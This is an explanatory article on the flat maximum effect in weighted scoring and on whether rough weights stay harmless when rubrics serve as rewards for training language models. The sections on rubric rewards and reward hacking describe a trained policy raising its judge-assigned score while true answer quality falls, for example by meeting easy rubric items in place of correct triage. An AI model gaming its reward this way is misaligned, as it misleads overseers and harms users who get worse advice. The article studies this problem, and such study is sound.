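# Does the Flat Maximum Effect Hold When a Model Is Trained on the Weighted Score?

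## The flat maximum effect and rubrics used as training rewards

The flat maximum effect is the finding that the quality of a weighted sum changes little as its weights move away from the best ones. Psychologists and statisticians established it for prediction problems, such as using test scores and grades to predict how well an applicant will do in graduate school. The same issue arises when a language model is trained on a rubric. For example, a physician writes thirty items that a good answer to a medical question should meet and gives each a rough weight, high for the essential ones and low for the optional ones. A second model checks an answer against the items, a program adds up the weights of the items met, and training pushes the first model toward answers with a higher total. The older research suggests that the physician doesn't need to choose the weights precisely. But that research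 mostly dealt with people whose test scores and grades were already fixed, so it doesn't settle whether rough weights stay harmless once training pushes a model to raise the total.

### Cues, outcomes and weights

An admissions committee wants to know how good a student each applicant will turn out to be. This is the *outcome*, and nobody can observe it yet. The committee can predict it from two *cues*, or measured features, which are the applicant's undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American entrance test for graduate study. A *composite* is the sum of the cues after each is multiplied by a weight.

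In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared two applicants, one with a GRE score of 750 and a GPA of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. The two measures need a common scale before they are added, because a gap of 70 test points would swamp a gap of 0.4 grade points. Dawes put the range for serious applicants at 500 to 800 on the test and 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. On a crude scale from 0 at the bottom of each range to 1 at the top, the first applicant scores 0.83 on the test and 0.30 in grades, and the second scores 0.60 and 0.70. Equal weights put the second applicant ahead, 0.65 to 0.57. Doubling the weight of the test puts the first applicant ahead, 0.66 to 0.63.

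Weights can decide a close call between two applicants with opposite strengths, but the flat maximum effect is about the whole pool. Applicants with high test scores tend to have high grades too, so for most pairs one applicant is ahead, or nearly ahead, on both. The two formulas therefore rank the pool in much the same order and predict the outcome about equally well. This depends on the cues, here test scores and grades, being positively correlated and on every weight having the right sign. The effect doesn't cover a formula that subtracts grades.

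Dawes credited the name "flat maximum" to von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), whose report *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* covers experiments in which psychologists pay people for accurate answers about what they see or hear. In a graph of a participant's expected payment against the response given, the curve is nearly level around its peak, so the participant can stray a fair way from the best response and lose almost nothing. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards complained that such payments are weak instructions because they show the participant what to do but "don't punish him much for not doing it". They added that researchers had already rediscovered flat maxima "perhaps a dozen times". Dawes applied the idea to weights, where the designer of a formula can stray a fair way from the best weights and lose almost no predictive accuracy.

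The difference between the two uses of the phrase matters for training. The 1973 report describes variation in the behavior of someone paid according to a score, whereas in Dawes's version the weights vary and nobody reacts to them. Training on a rubric involves both kinds of variation, because a designer picks the weights and a model then changes its responses to suit them.

A *proper* linear model uses the weights that best predict the outcome in some body of data. An *improper* one uses weights from another source, such as intuition, a random draw, or a decision to make them all equal. Dawes concluded that improper models do well enough that experts are useful mainly for picking cues and knowing which direction of each cue is favorable. Experts are bad at combining the cues in their heads. Dawes repeated a line from an earlier article with Bernard Corrigan, which said the job is to "know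 what variables to look at and then know how to add". This advice assumes that more of each cue goes with more of the outcome, whatever the values of the other cues.

Some later writers treated the flatness as a nuisance because it prevents researchers from telling rival models of judgment apart. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) defended it as useful because, when several scoring systems predict about equally well, the user can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to apply. Its examples were credit scoring and predicting sudden infant death.

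Dawes also thought improper models suited cases where nobody can measure the outcome. His example was a student's eventual "professional self-actualization", which has no good definition and would take at least twenty years to observe. A committee can still list cues that should correlate with it, give each the right sign, and add them up. Rubric writers are in much the same position. They usually have no measurement of "a good answer" to fit weights to, only a list of things an expert believes good answers contain.

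### How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring each response it produces with a number, the *reward*, and adjusting the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often calculate the reward by comparing the answer with a known one or running tests. Medical advice has no similar check, so developers have turned to rubrics there.

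Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the version that many later papers start from. Each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 *items*, each a single requirement that a response either meets or does not. (Most papers call these criteria. In psychology "criterion" means the outcome, so "item" avoids a muddle.) A language model acting as *judge* reads a response and returns a verdict on every item. The reward is the normalized weighted sum of the verdicts:

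$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $k$ the number of items and $w_j$ the weight of item $j$. The verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the item met and 0 if not. A response gets 1 if it meets every item and 0 if it meets none.

The weights in that work were rough. Each item carried one of four labels, and the researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", the label for common errors. They worded pitfalls positively, so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the error. Language models wrote the items from reference answers, which stood in for the expert. Some rubrics instead give undesirable properties a negative weight. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026),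 a response then earns the size of that weight when it avoids the property, which has the same effect as wording the item positively.

Developers can set weights by hand, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods: learning them from people's preferences between responses, deriving them from the correlations among items, or adjusting them during training. Developers can also avoid explicit weights by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. The usual choice is still *additive aggregation*, which means scoring each item separately and summing the weighted results.

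A weighted sum can give the same reward to a response that meets the essential item and one that misses it. In an invented example, a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. The rubric has four items: telling the parent to seek urgent care (essential, 1.0), explaining how to take the temperature (important, 0.7), reminding the parent to keep feeding the baby (optional, 0.3) and not recommending aspirin (pitfall, 0.9). The weights add up to 2.9. One response tells the parent to seek urgent care and avoids aspirin but omits the other two items, so its reward is 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Another meets every item except urgent care and gets the same reward. With equal weights, the second response would score higher, 0.75 to 0.50.

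Making up for a missed item by satisfying others is called *compensation*. Admissions committees usually want some of it, since good grades should be able to offset a middling test score. It is harder to defend in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that correct triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is "not one criterion among thirty", although a weighted sum treats it as one. It also points out that each item adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard the item is to satisfy. If the correct triage decision and a reminder to drink water carry equal weight, maximizing reward does not favor the decision, and the reminder is far easier to produce.

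Most of the work on rubric rewards feeds them into an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Gunjal and colleagues had the policy write 16 responses to each prompt, had the judge score them all, and then updated the policy. The update depends on how each response compares with the others in its group. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe the step, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ from the reward $R_i$ of response $i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

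$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The result, called the *advantage*, is positive for responses that score above their group's average and negative for those that score below it. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Because rewards are compared within a group, an item's assigned weight is a poor guide to its influence. If all 16 responses meet an item, or all 16 miss it, the item adds the same amount to every reward and drops out of the comparison for that step, whatever its weight. Even an essential item has no influence if the policy never satisfies it. Fan and colleagues show that an item's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for responses that truly meet the item and for those that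 do not. If a judge credits a clear item 90% of the time when a response meets it and 10% when it doesn't, and a vague item 60% and 40% of the time, the gaps are 0.8 and 0.2. Under equal assigned weights, the clear item therefore has four times the influence of the vague one. Dawes could put cues on a common scale once, but in training the spread of verdicts on each item shifts as the policy changes, and effective weights shift with it.

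### When the score rises and the quality falls

*Reward hacking* is raising the trained score while the intended quality falls. Mahmoud and colleagues say a rubric leaves room for it because training optimizes the policy to pass the rubric according to a particular judge, without accounting for the aim behind the rubric. They separate two causes. A judge may credit an item that a response does not really meet, or the judge may be right about every item while the rubric leaves out something important. Yang and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, as the policy learning to score well with the training judge in ways that a stronger judge does not reward on new kinds of test. Compensation between items is another cause, and it can do damage even with an accurate judge and a complete rubric. Weights affect compensation most directly, because they set how much of one item makes up for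 another. Several groups have found reward hacking in actual training runs on rubrics.

### Two claims under one name

People who invoke the flat maximum effect often conflate two claims. The first is that composites with different weights rank people or responses in nearly the same order. The second is that these rankings are close to the best attainable.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, measured separately how much the weights matter and how good the result is. The first measure was the correlation between evaluations made with the decision maker's true weights and those made with other weights. The second was how much value the decision maker loses by acting on the wrong weights. McClelland added the second measure because a decision procedure exists to produce a decision, and a high correlation between two sets of evaluations does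 not show how much value a bad decision loses.

A score can be insensitive to its weights and still be a poor measure. Suppose medical school applicants were ranked by test scores and grades, and neither was related to how well they would later comfort frightened patients. The two cues would still correlate with each other, so every sensible weighting would give nearly the same ranking, but none of those rankings would predict how well applicants would comfort patients. In a more extreme case, a rubric might have thirty items that each credit a response for mentioning some topic, and no item that checks whether the response is true. A response that mentioned all thirty topics and got half of them wrong would earn full marks under any positive weights.

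What counts as "best attainable" also depends on the comparison. Research on prediction mostly compares a composite with the best weighted sum of the same cues, ignoring unmeasured cues and any way of combining cues other than adding them. For a trained model, the natural comparison is the best policy that training could have produced from the same starting point, which is a harder standard to meet.

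The remedy depends on which claim fails. If training with different weights produces very different policies, some of them bad, then rough weights are dangerous, and experts should choose weights more carefully or have an algorithm learn them. If every reasonable set of weights leads to the same disappointing policy, choosing weights more carefully won't help, and any improvement has to come from changing the items, the judge or the way of combining the verdicts.

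### Scoring responses and producing them

A committee that reweights its formula changes the order of the applicants but not their grades. Likewise, a researcher who scores a stored set of model responses under two sets of weights changes their order but not the responses themselves.

Training is different, as the quantity it maximizes makes plain. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as

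$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ written by the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Because training adjusts the policy that writes the responses, changing the rubric weights changes the reward and, in time, the responses to be scored. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it was before training, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. A small $\beta$ and a long training run mean high *optimization pressure*, which is how far training or selection pushes responses toward a higher score. Some developers leave the penalty out.

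The flat maximum effect needs positively correlated cues, and that correlation is a fact about a particular pool of people or responses. Before training, responses that judge the urgency of a fever correctly may well also tend to ask sensible questions and mention fluids, since all of these can come from the same grasp of the case. But nothing in the reward preserves that link. Training can make nearly every response mention fluids while the judgment of urgency stays the same or gets worse, and then mentioning fluids is only weak evidence that a response judged the urgency correctly. The weights determine how much each item counts toward the score, and during training they also help determine which items the policy gets better at.

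## Why weights hardly matter on fixed data

For a fixed pool of cases, a short calculation gives the maximum disagreement between two sets of weights. In the applicant example, we rescale test scores and grades to each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call their correlation across the pool $r$. One committee gives the test a weight of $w$ and grades a weight of $1-w$, and another uses $u$ and $1-u$. If their weighted scores correlate at close to 1, the committees rank the applicants in nearly the same order, however much they disagree about the importance of tests.

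### Two cues

Multiplying one composite by the other and averaging over the pool gives their covariance. The square of each cue averages 1 and the product of the two cues averages $r$, so the covariance is

$$wu+(1-w)(1-u)+r\,[\,w(1-u)+u(1-w)\,]=1-(w+u-2wu)(1-r)$$

Putting $u=w$ into the same expression gives a composite's variance, $1-2w(1-w)(1-r)$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation $\rho$ between the composites, which is the first theorem in McClelland's report:

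$$\rho=\frac{1-(w+u-2wu)(1-r)}{\sqrt{[1-2w(1-w)(1-r)]\,[1-2u(1-u)(1-r)]}}$$

Every term that contains a weight carries the factor $1-r$. The weights therefore matter less as the cues become more alike, and at $r=1$ they don't matter at all. If one committee uses equal weights, $u=\tfrac12$ and the formula shrinks to

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{(1+r)/2}{1-2w(1-w)(1-r)}}$$

When two cues are uncorrelated, their equally weighted composite correlates 0.89 with the true composite if the true weights are 3 to 1, and 0.83 if they are 5 to 1. The correlation is lowest, at 0.71, when all the true weight is on one cue, and it can't fall below that for two cues with any nonnegative correlation. If the cues correlate at $r=0.5$, the 3-to-1 figure rises to 0.96, and the scores of a committee that doubles the weight of the test correlate 0.98 with those of an equal-weights committee. It is fair to say that weights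 hardly matter at 0.96 or 0.98, but this overstates the case at 0.71, where the composites share only half their variance.

Weights do matter when the cues are negatively correlated. If the true weights of two cues are 3 to 1, the equally weighted score correlates 0.76 with the true score when the correlation between the cues is $r=-0.5$, and 0.42 when $r=-0.9$. McClelland argues against equal weights using decisions where the cues are strongly negatively correlated.

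The calculation also requires weights with the right signs and cues with comparable spreads. A committee that added test scores and subtracted grades would get a composite with zero correlation to the equal-weights one, whatever the value of $r$. Rubric items can differ in spread even when each is scored 0 or 1. An item that half of responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that 99% meet has a standard deviation of 0.1. At equal weights, the first item moves the composite five times as much as the second.

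Finally, $r$ is a constant, because reweighting leaves the applicants' scores and grades as they were.

### More than two cues

With $k$ cues that all correlate $r$ with one another, the worst case for equal weights is still a true formula that uses one cue and ignores the rest. That cue's covariance with the sum of all the cues is $1+(k-1)r$, and the variance of the sum is $k$ times as large. The smallest possible squared correlation is therefore

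$$\rho^2_{\min}=\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

McClelland credits this bound to Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who published it in 1975. For ten cues with $r=0.5$, it gives a minimum squared correlation of 0.55, or a correlation of about 0.74. For uncorrelated cues, the minimum correlation falls from 0.71 with two cues to 0.32 with ten. In McClelland's example of eight cues with $r=-0.11$, the squared correlation can fall to 0.03.

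A designer who writes ten items seldom wants to ignore nine of them, so the floor is a poor guide to ordinary disagreements about weights. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, derived a more useful approximation:

$$\rho^2\approx\frac{1}{1+v^2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so it measures how uneven they are. Coefficient alpha, $\alpha$, measures how consistent the items are with one another. If all the items have the same standard deviation and every pair has correlation $r$, then $\alpha=kr/(1+(k-1)r)$ and the formula is exact.

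The formula can be applied to an invented rubric that uses the hand-set weights of Gunjal and colleagues. The rubric has three essential items (weight 1.0), three important items (0.7), two optional items (0.3) and two pitfalls (0.9), which gives $v=0.34$. The middle column shows the correlations the formula gives if responses meet all ten items equally often, and the right-hand column shows the floor.

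| Correlation between each pair of items | Rubric weights against equal weights | All weight on one item against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| −0.05 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

On a fixed set of responses, careful labels and equal weights therefore give almost the same scores unless the items are negatively correlated. The correlations in the last two rows, where the drop occurs, look close to zero, but −0.10 is already near the limit. Ten items cannot all correlate below −0.11 with one another because they cannot all move in opposite directions.

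Rozeboom's larger point was that the average correlation between items isn't enough to determine how much the weights matter, because items can form clusters. Suppose five items check whether an answer is correct and five check whether it is complete. Items in the same cluster correlate 0.6, and items in different clusters correlate 0.1. If a designer gives the correctness items three times the weight of the completeness items, the composite correlates 0.92 with the equally weighted one. If the designer instead assigned the same weights to the ten items at random, the expected correlation would be about 0.98.

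If the correlation between clusters is instead −0.4, complete answers tend to be less correct. The average correlation over all pairs of items is still slightly positive (0.04), but the correlation between the two composites falls to 0.71. Weights that favor one cluster over another can matter a lot even when most pairs of items within each cluster agree.

### Wainer's theorem and its correction

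The mathematics goes back to 1938, when the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that with enough intercorrelated cues, virtually any weighting yields the same prediction. He considered tests for which no outcome was available. Harold Gulliksen gave a more general version in 1950, also for mental tests. Their results correspond to the case in Rozeboom's formula where many positively correlated cues push $\alpha$ toward 1 while the weights stay moderately uneven.

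The best-known statement is in Wainer (1976), *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*. Its theorem concerns $k$ uncorrelated cues and an outcome, all with variance 1, where the true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the theorem, replacing every weight with 0.5 produces an expected loss of less than $k/96$ of the outcome's variance.

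In the proof, a weight that is off by $\gamma$ loses $\gamma^2$ of the variance. Wainer averaged $\gamma^2$ over errors from −0.25 to 0.25 and got 1/96 per cue, but the printed calculation integrates over that range without dividing by its width, 0.5. Dividing gives 1/48. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, reports that James Laughlin had also found the loss to be twice the theorem's limit. A year later, McClelland's report still gave the uncorrected maximum loss for two cues, 2.1%, instead of the corrected 4.2%.

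Rozeboom found a more awkward problem, which is that the theorem's premises can hold for at most three cues. When cues are uncorrelated, the squares of their true weights add up to the share of the outcome's variance that they explain, which cannot exceed 1. Weights that average 0.5 have squares that average more than 0.25, so four such cues would explain more than all of the variance.

These errors weaken the theorem more than the conclusion people drew from it. The composite formulas do not depend on Wainer's premises, and they still show high agreement when cues are positively correlated. But the errors do remove the general guarantee, because the size of the loss depends on the particular cues and weights.

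Wainer's practical advice matched Dawes's, except that Wainer also told users to drop any cue whose direction is unclear. The psychologist Bert Green commented that test makers had worked this way since the Army Alpha, the US Army's First World War intelligence test. They threw out poor items and counted correct answers, and most attempts to weight the items individually brought little improvement.

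### Equal and random weights on real predictions

The evidence from data began with Dawes's attempt to explain why a linear model fitted to an expert's judgments usually predicted outcomes better than the expert did. Dawes supposed that the model kept the expert's sound principles and dropped the effects of fatigue and boredom, but later admitted that this was a mistake. To test the idea, Dawes asked an assistant to build 10,000 models with random weights for each prediction problem. The assistant put the cues on a common scale, gave each weight the right sign and drew its size from a normal distribution (Dawes, 1972, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*). On average, these models did about as well as the models of experts, so the experts' particular weights had contributed little.

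Dawes and Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome, as Dawes reported it in 1979. "Regression on new cases" means weights fitted to one part of the data and tested on another, and "best weights in sample" means weights fitted and tested on the same cases.

| Prediction | Human judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best weights in sample |
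|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

The psychiatric data covered 861 patients with 11 scores each from a personality questionnaire, and 29 clinicians judged them. The two rows on grades cover the same 90 Illinois graduate students, described by 10 measures, and differ only in the judges, so they are not independent evidence for the weighting methods. The faculty ratings covered 111 Oregon students with three cues, but the figure for human judgment comes from only 23 of them. In the last study, people estimated values that experimenters had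 assigned to ellipses using a formula based on size, eccentricity and grayness.

Equal weights beat both the human judges and the average random model every time. The second result follows mathematically, because the equal-weights composite is in effect an average of all the random ones, and averaging cancels their individual errors. Random weights achieved 81% to 88% of the correlation that equal weights did, so even in the studies that made the flat maximum famous, careless weights noticeably lowered the correlation. These figures are averages over 10,000 draws, so some single draws must have done worse.

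Whether equal weights predict as well as regression depends on the amount of data. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights. The Illinois data had nine cases per cue, and equal weights predicted better. The psychiatric data had 78 per cue, and regression predicted better, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Squaring these correlations, regression explained 21% of the variance in diagnoses and equal weights explained 12%, so equal weights lost nearly half of the variance that regression explained.

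The signs of the cues may be part of the reason. Patients were more likely to be psychotic if they scored high for schizophrenia and low for depression, so the depression score had to be reversed before the scores were added. If disturbed patients tend to score high on both scales, the reversal turns a positive correlation into a negative one. So giving every cue the right sign can violate the other condition, that the cues correlate positively.

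The ellipse experiment addresses a different worry, that outcomes are rarely a plain sum of cues. The experimenters' formula multiplied the three dimensions in pairs and added the products, yet a simple sum correlated 0.97 with it. Dawes and Mark Gold also looked at conjunctive rules, under which a case passes only if it is high enough on both of two cues. On a graph of the two cues, the boundary between passing and failing has a sharp corner. As measurement error in the cues grows, the best boundary for the measured values gets closer to a straight line, which is what a weighted sum produces. Measurement error therefore makes a weighted sum look better than it would with clean measurements.

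### When fitted weights win

Newman thought enthusiasts for equal weights had gone too far and tested equal weights in simulations against ridge regression, a stronger rival than ordinary regression. Ordinary regression becomes unstable when cues are highly correlated. In one example, the outcome was twice one cue plus three times a second plus five times a third, but ordinary regression gave the second cue a weight of −0.62. Ridge regression reduces this problem by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the cues' correlation matrix before solving for the weights, which pulls them toward zero and makes them vary less from sample to sample. With a constant of 0.1, the second cue's weight became 0.09, which at least has the right sign.

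Newman compared the methods by their average squared error on new simulated cases. The outcome had a variance of 1 before any added noise, so an error of 0.5 means half the variance remained unexplained. One simulation was modeled on data from 174 college students, with four cues whose true weights were all positive, from 0.10 to 0.37. With 25 cases and no added noise, equal weights had an error of 0.532, compared with 0.546 for ridge regression and 0.560 for ordinary regression. With 200 cases, the error was 0.525 for both kinds of regression and 0.528 for equal weights. Newman was surprised that equal weights did so well in the larger samples.

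Another simulation gave one of three cues a true weight of almost exactly zero. With 25 cases, equal weights then did much worse than ridge regression, with an error of 0.303 against 0.227. An expert would have approved that cue because it correlated 0.47 with the outcome, but it added nothing once the other two were known. Even so, Newman's correlations imply that the equal-weights composite correlated 0.84 with the outcome, compared with 0.91 for the best weighted sum. A loss of that size could matter in selecting medical students, but it would not reorder the whole pool.

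Equal weights did worst with suppressor cues. These cues measure something irrelevant in the other cues, so subtracting them removes it. In one case, two cues correlated 0.7 with the outcome and a third didn't correlate with it at all, but all three correlated 0.5 with one another. The best formula gives the third cue a weight of −0.7. Equal weights, which add it instead, had an error of 0.719, compared with 0.206 for ridge regression. Ridge regression did best in all nine patterns of this kind that Newman tried.

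Newman concluded that equal weights are rarely appropriate, except for small samples in which the true weights are all positive and fairly similar. The simulations do show that equal weights are not always close to the best weighted sum. They also narrow the condition about signs, because an expert has to know the sign a cue takes alongside the other cues, which can differ from the sign of its own correlation with the outcome. But ridge regression needs cases with a measured outcome. A rubric writer who has none must choose among weights set by judgment, where the composite formulas apply.

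### Reweighting scores for AI agents

The same stability appears when researchers reweight scores for work AI systems have already finished. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 management consulting tasks to three agents that search for information and write reports, based on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Half of each score was the share of about 15 yes-or-no checks that the response passed. The other half was the average of five grades from a former consultant, on matters such as accurate data and sound analysis. Any grade of zero reduced the whole score to zero. Out of 100, o3 averaged 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5.

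The researchers then tried four other weightings. Three gave the consultant's grades 60%, 65% or 75% of the score. The fourth weighted the checks and each grade by how well they tracked a separate decision on whether the response was acceptable. No agent's average moved by as much as 1.5 points, and the agents' ranking stayed the same.

The two-cue formula would predict this result. The checks and the average grade correlated 0.80, so if their spreads were also similar, a composite with equal weights and one with weights of 25% and 75% would correlate about 0.99. The five grades correlated 0.60 with one another on average, which also limits the effect of reweighting them. The test is mild, though, because the agents were already 9 and 14 points apart and none of the alternative weightings gave the checks more than half of the score.

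Other scoring choices made more difference than the weights. When Asthana and colleagues dropped the rule that a single zero grade makes the whole score zero, Claude gained 11.7 points, about nine times the largest shift from any reweighting, but stayed third. Ranking the agents by the number of tasks each did best on, with ties split, put Gemini first with 26.3 wins to o3's 24.8.

Weights on the types of task could also have changed the winner. Claude led with 65.0 on tasks that required working out which unstated quantities to calculate, where o3 scored 46.7 and Gemini 19.5. The order reversed on tasks with a strict output format, where Gemini scored 68.0, o3 59.1 and Claude 12.8. If only these two types are combined, equal weights put o3 first, weighting the calculation tasks 3 to 1 puts Claude first, and weighting the format tasks 4 to 1 puts Gemini first. These averages come from only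 13 and 18 tasks, but they show how the choice of weights can change the winner when scores on two types of task are negatively correlated.

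## Choosing the best option instead of predicting all of them

A firm that wants to buy one of those three consulting agents needs to find the best one, which doesn't require accurate scores for all three. McClelland accepted the algebra behind equal weights but objected to using it for this kind of choice, because the options worth considering tend to be better than each other in some ways and worse in others.

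### Correlations along the frontier

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute (decision researchers' term for a cue that someone values) and better on at least one. An applicant with a GRE score of 700 and a GPA of 3.8 dominates one with 400 and 2.5, and no positive weights can reverse their order. Changing the weights can therefore only affect which of the undominated options scores highest. These options make up the *Pareto frontier*. With two attributes, moving along the frontier improves one and worsens the other, so the frontier applicants with higher GRE scores have lower GPAs, even if the two measures rise together in the whole pool.

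McClelland drew on a 1976 report by Newman, David Seaver and Ward Edwards, which gave two reasons to expect trade-offs in almost any decision. Some trade-offs exist in the world, as when a faster commute costs more. Others appear only after the chooser removes the dominated options.

Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, used eight imaginary cars with random ratings on four attributes to illustrate the effect of removing dominated options. All six correlations between pairs of attributes were positive, ranging from 0.06 to 0.57 and averaging 0.32. Four of the cars were dominated. Among the other four, one pair of attributes correlated −0.89 and another −0.62, but two pairs became more positively correlated, and the average fell to 0.02. With more than two attributes, removing dominated options doesn't necessarily make every pair of attributes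 negatively correlated.

Real cars show both kinds of trade-off. *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) lists the prices of 24 cars and the quality points the Automobile Club of Southern California gave them. Better cars tended to cost more, so quality and cheapness correlate about −0.66 across all 24. Among the eight cars that are undominated on those two attributes, the correlation is −0.87.

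To see which correlations are typical, McClelland used a family of curves as model frontiers, with each attribute running from 0 at worst to 1 at best:

$$x_1^a+x_2^a=1$$

The exponent $a$ sets how sharp the trade-off is. At $a=1$ the frontier is a straight line, and a gain on one attribute means an equal loss on the other. At $a=2$ it is a quarter circle. At $a=8$ it bulges so far toward the corner that one option scores 0.92 on both attributes. McClelland thought few real decisions would fall outside the range from 1 to 8. Above 8, one option is close to perfect, and choosing it doesn't require a formula. Below 1, the curve bends inward, and a weighted sum always selects an option that is best on one attribute and worst on the other.

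The correlation between the attributes is −1 on the straight line. Simulations with 5,000 random options per curve gave −0.93 at $a=2$, −0.86 at $a=3$ and −0.73 at $a=8$. These figures describe the curves rather than a survey of decisions. Some frontiers have correlations as weak as zero. McClelland invited readers to construct a reasonable set of options with a correlation weaker than −0.7.

Equal weights do much worse at these correlations than in applicant pools. Suppose the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. By the two-cue formula, equal weights explain 92% of the variance in the true evaluations in a pool where the cues correlate 0.5, but only 12.4% on the quarter circle.

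### How much value the wrong weights lose

McClelland's other measure, the share of attainable value kept, is the true value of the chosen option divided by the true value of the best available option.

On the quarter circle with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), which is worth 0.79. A chooser who uses equal weights picks (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.71 under the true weights, or 89% of the best. A chooser who reverses the true weights picks (0.32, 0.95), which is worth 0.47, or 60% of the best.

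On the quarter circle, if we draw each pair of weights as an arrow from the origin, the share of the value kept is the cosine of the angle between the arrows for the true weights and the weights the chooser used. Equal weights are 27 degrees off in this example and reversed weights are 53 degrees off. The cosine barely drops for small angles, so an error of 10 degrees would lose only 1.5% of the value. The maximum is therefore flat here too, but only for small angles.

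The width depends on how sharp the trade-off is. McClelland's theorem for these curves gives the following shares when the true weights are 3 to 1:

| Trade-off | Correlation on the frontier | Equal weights | 2 to 1, right order | All weight on the more important attribute | 3 to 1, wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe ($a=1.1$) | near −1 | 71% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Moderate ($a=2$) | −0.93 | 89% | 99% | 95% | 60% |
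| Milder ($a=3$) | −0.86 | 94% | 99% | 89% | 76% |
| Weak ($a=8$) | −0.73 | 98% | 100% | 80% | 92% |

When the trade-off is severe, a weighted sum selects an option close to one end of the frontier, and knowing which attribute matters more is enough to tell which end. Equal weights instead select an option in the middle, where a nearly straight frontier offers little of either attribute. When the trade-off is weak, options in the middle are excellent, and even reversed weights keep 92% of the value.

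Weights of 2 to 1 do well throughout the table, although they are wrong. On the quarter circle, they keep at least 89% of the value as long as they favor the right attribute. Knowing which attribute matters more rules out half of the possible directions for the true arrow, and the 2-to-1 arrow lies well inside the remaining half. McClelland concluded that ranking attributes by importance might give all the accuracy most decisions need. Ranking is much easier for an expert than assigning exact weights, but it takes more judgment than equal weighting.

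Seaver had found the same pattern in a 1973 simulation, which Stillwell and Edwards published. The simulation used 1,000 random options with five attributes and true weights of 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Scores with weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 correlated 0.97 with the true scores across all the options and 0.96 across the 100 undominated ones. With equal weights, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.51. Among the undominated options, nine of the ten correlations between pairs of attributes were negative.

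Equal weights can lose more as the number of attributes grows. Suppose one attribute has half of the true weight, the others share the rest equally, and the frontier extends the quarter circle to more dimensions. Equal weights are then right for two attributes, but they keep 87% of the value with four and 66% with eight. In general, on such a frontier they keep $1/\sqrt{1+v^2}$ of the value, where $v$ is the unevenness of the true weights, as in Rozeboom's formula.

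How much value equal weights keep depends on the rubric. For the invented ten-item rubric with hand-set labels, $v$ was 0.34, and equal weights would keep 95% of the value. If one item, such as correct triage, carried half of a ten-item rubric's value, equal weights would keep 60%. Both figures assume that the rates at which a model can meet the items trade off along a smooth, moderate curve. The real shape of the curve depends on the model and the items.

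### Why the two measures can disagree

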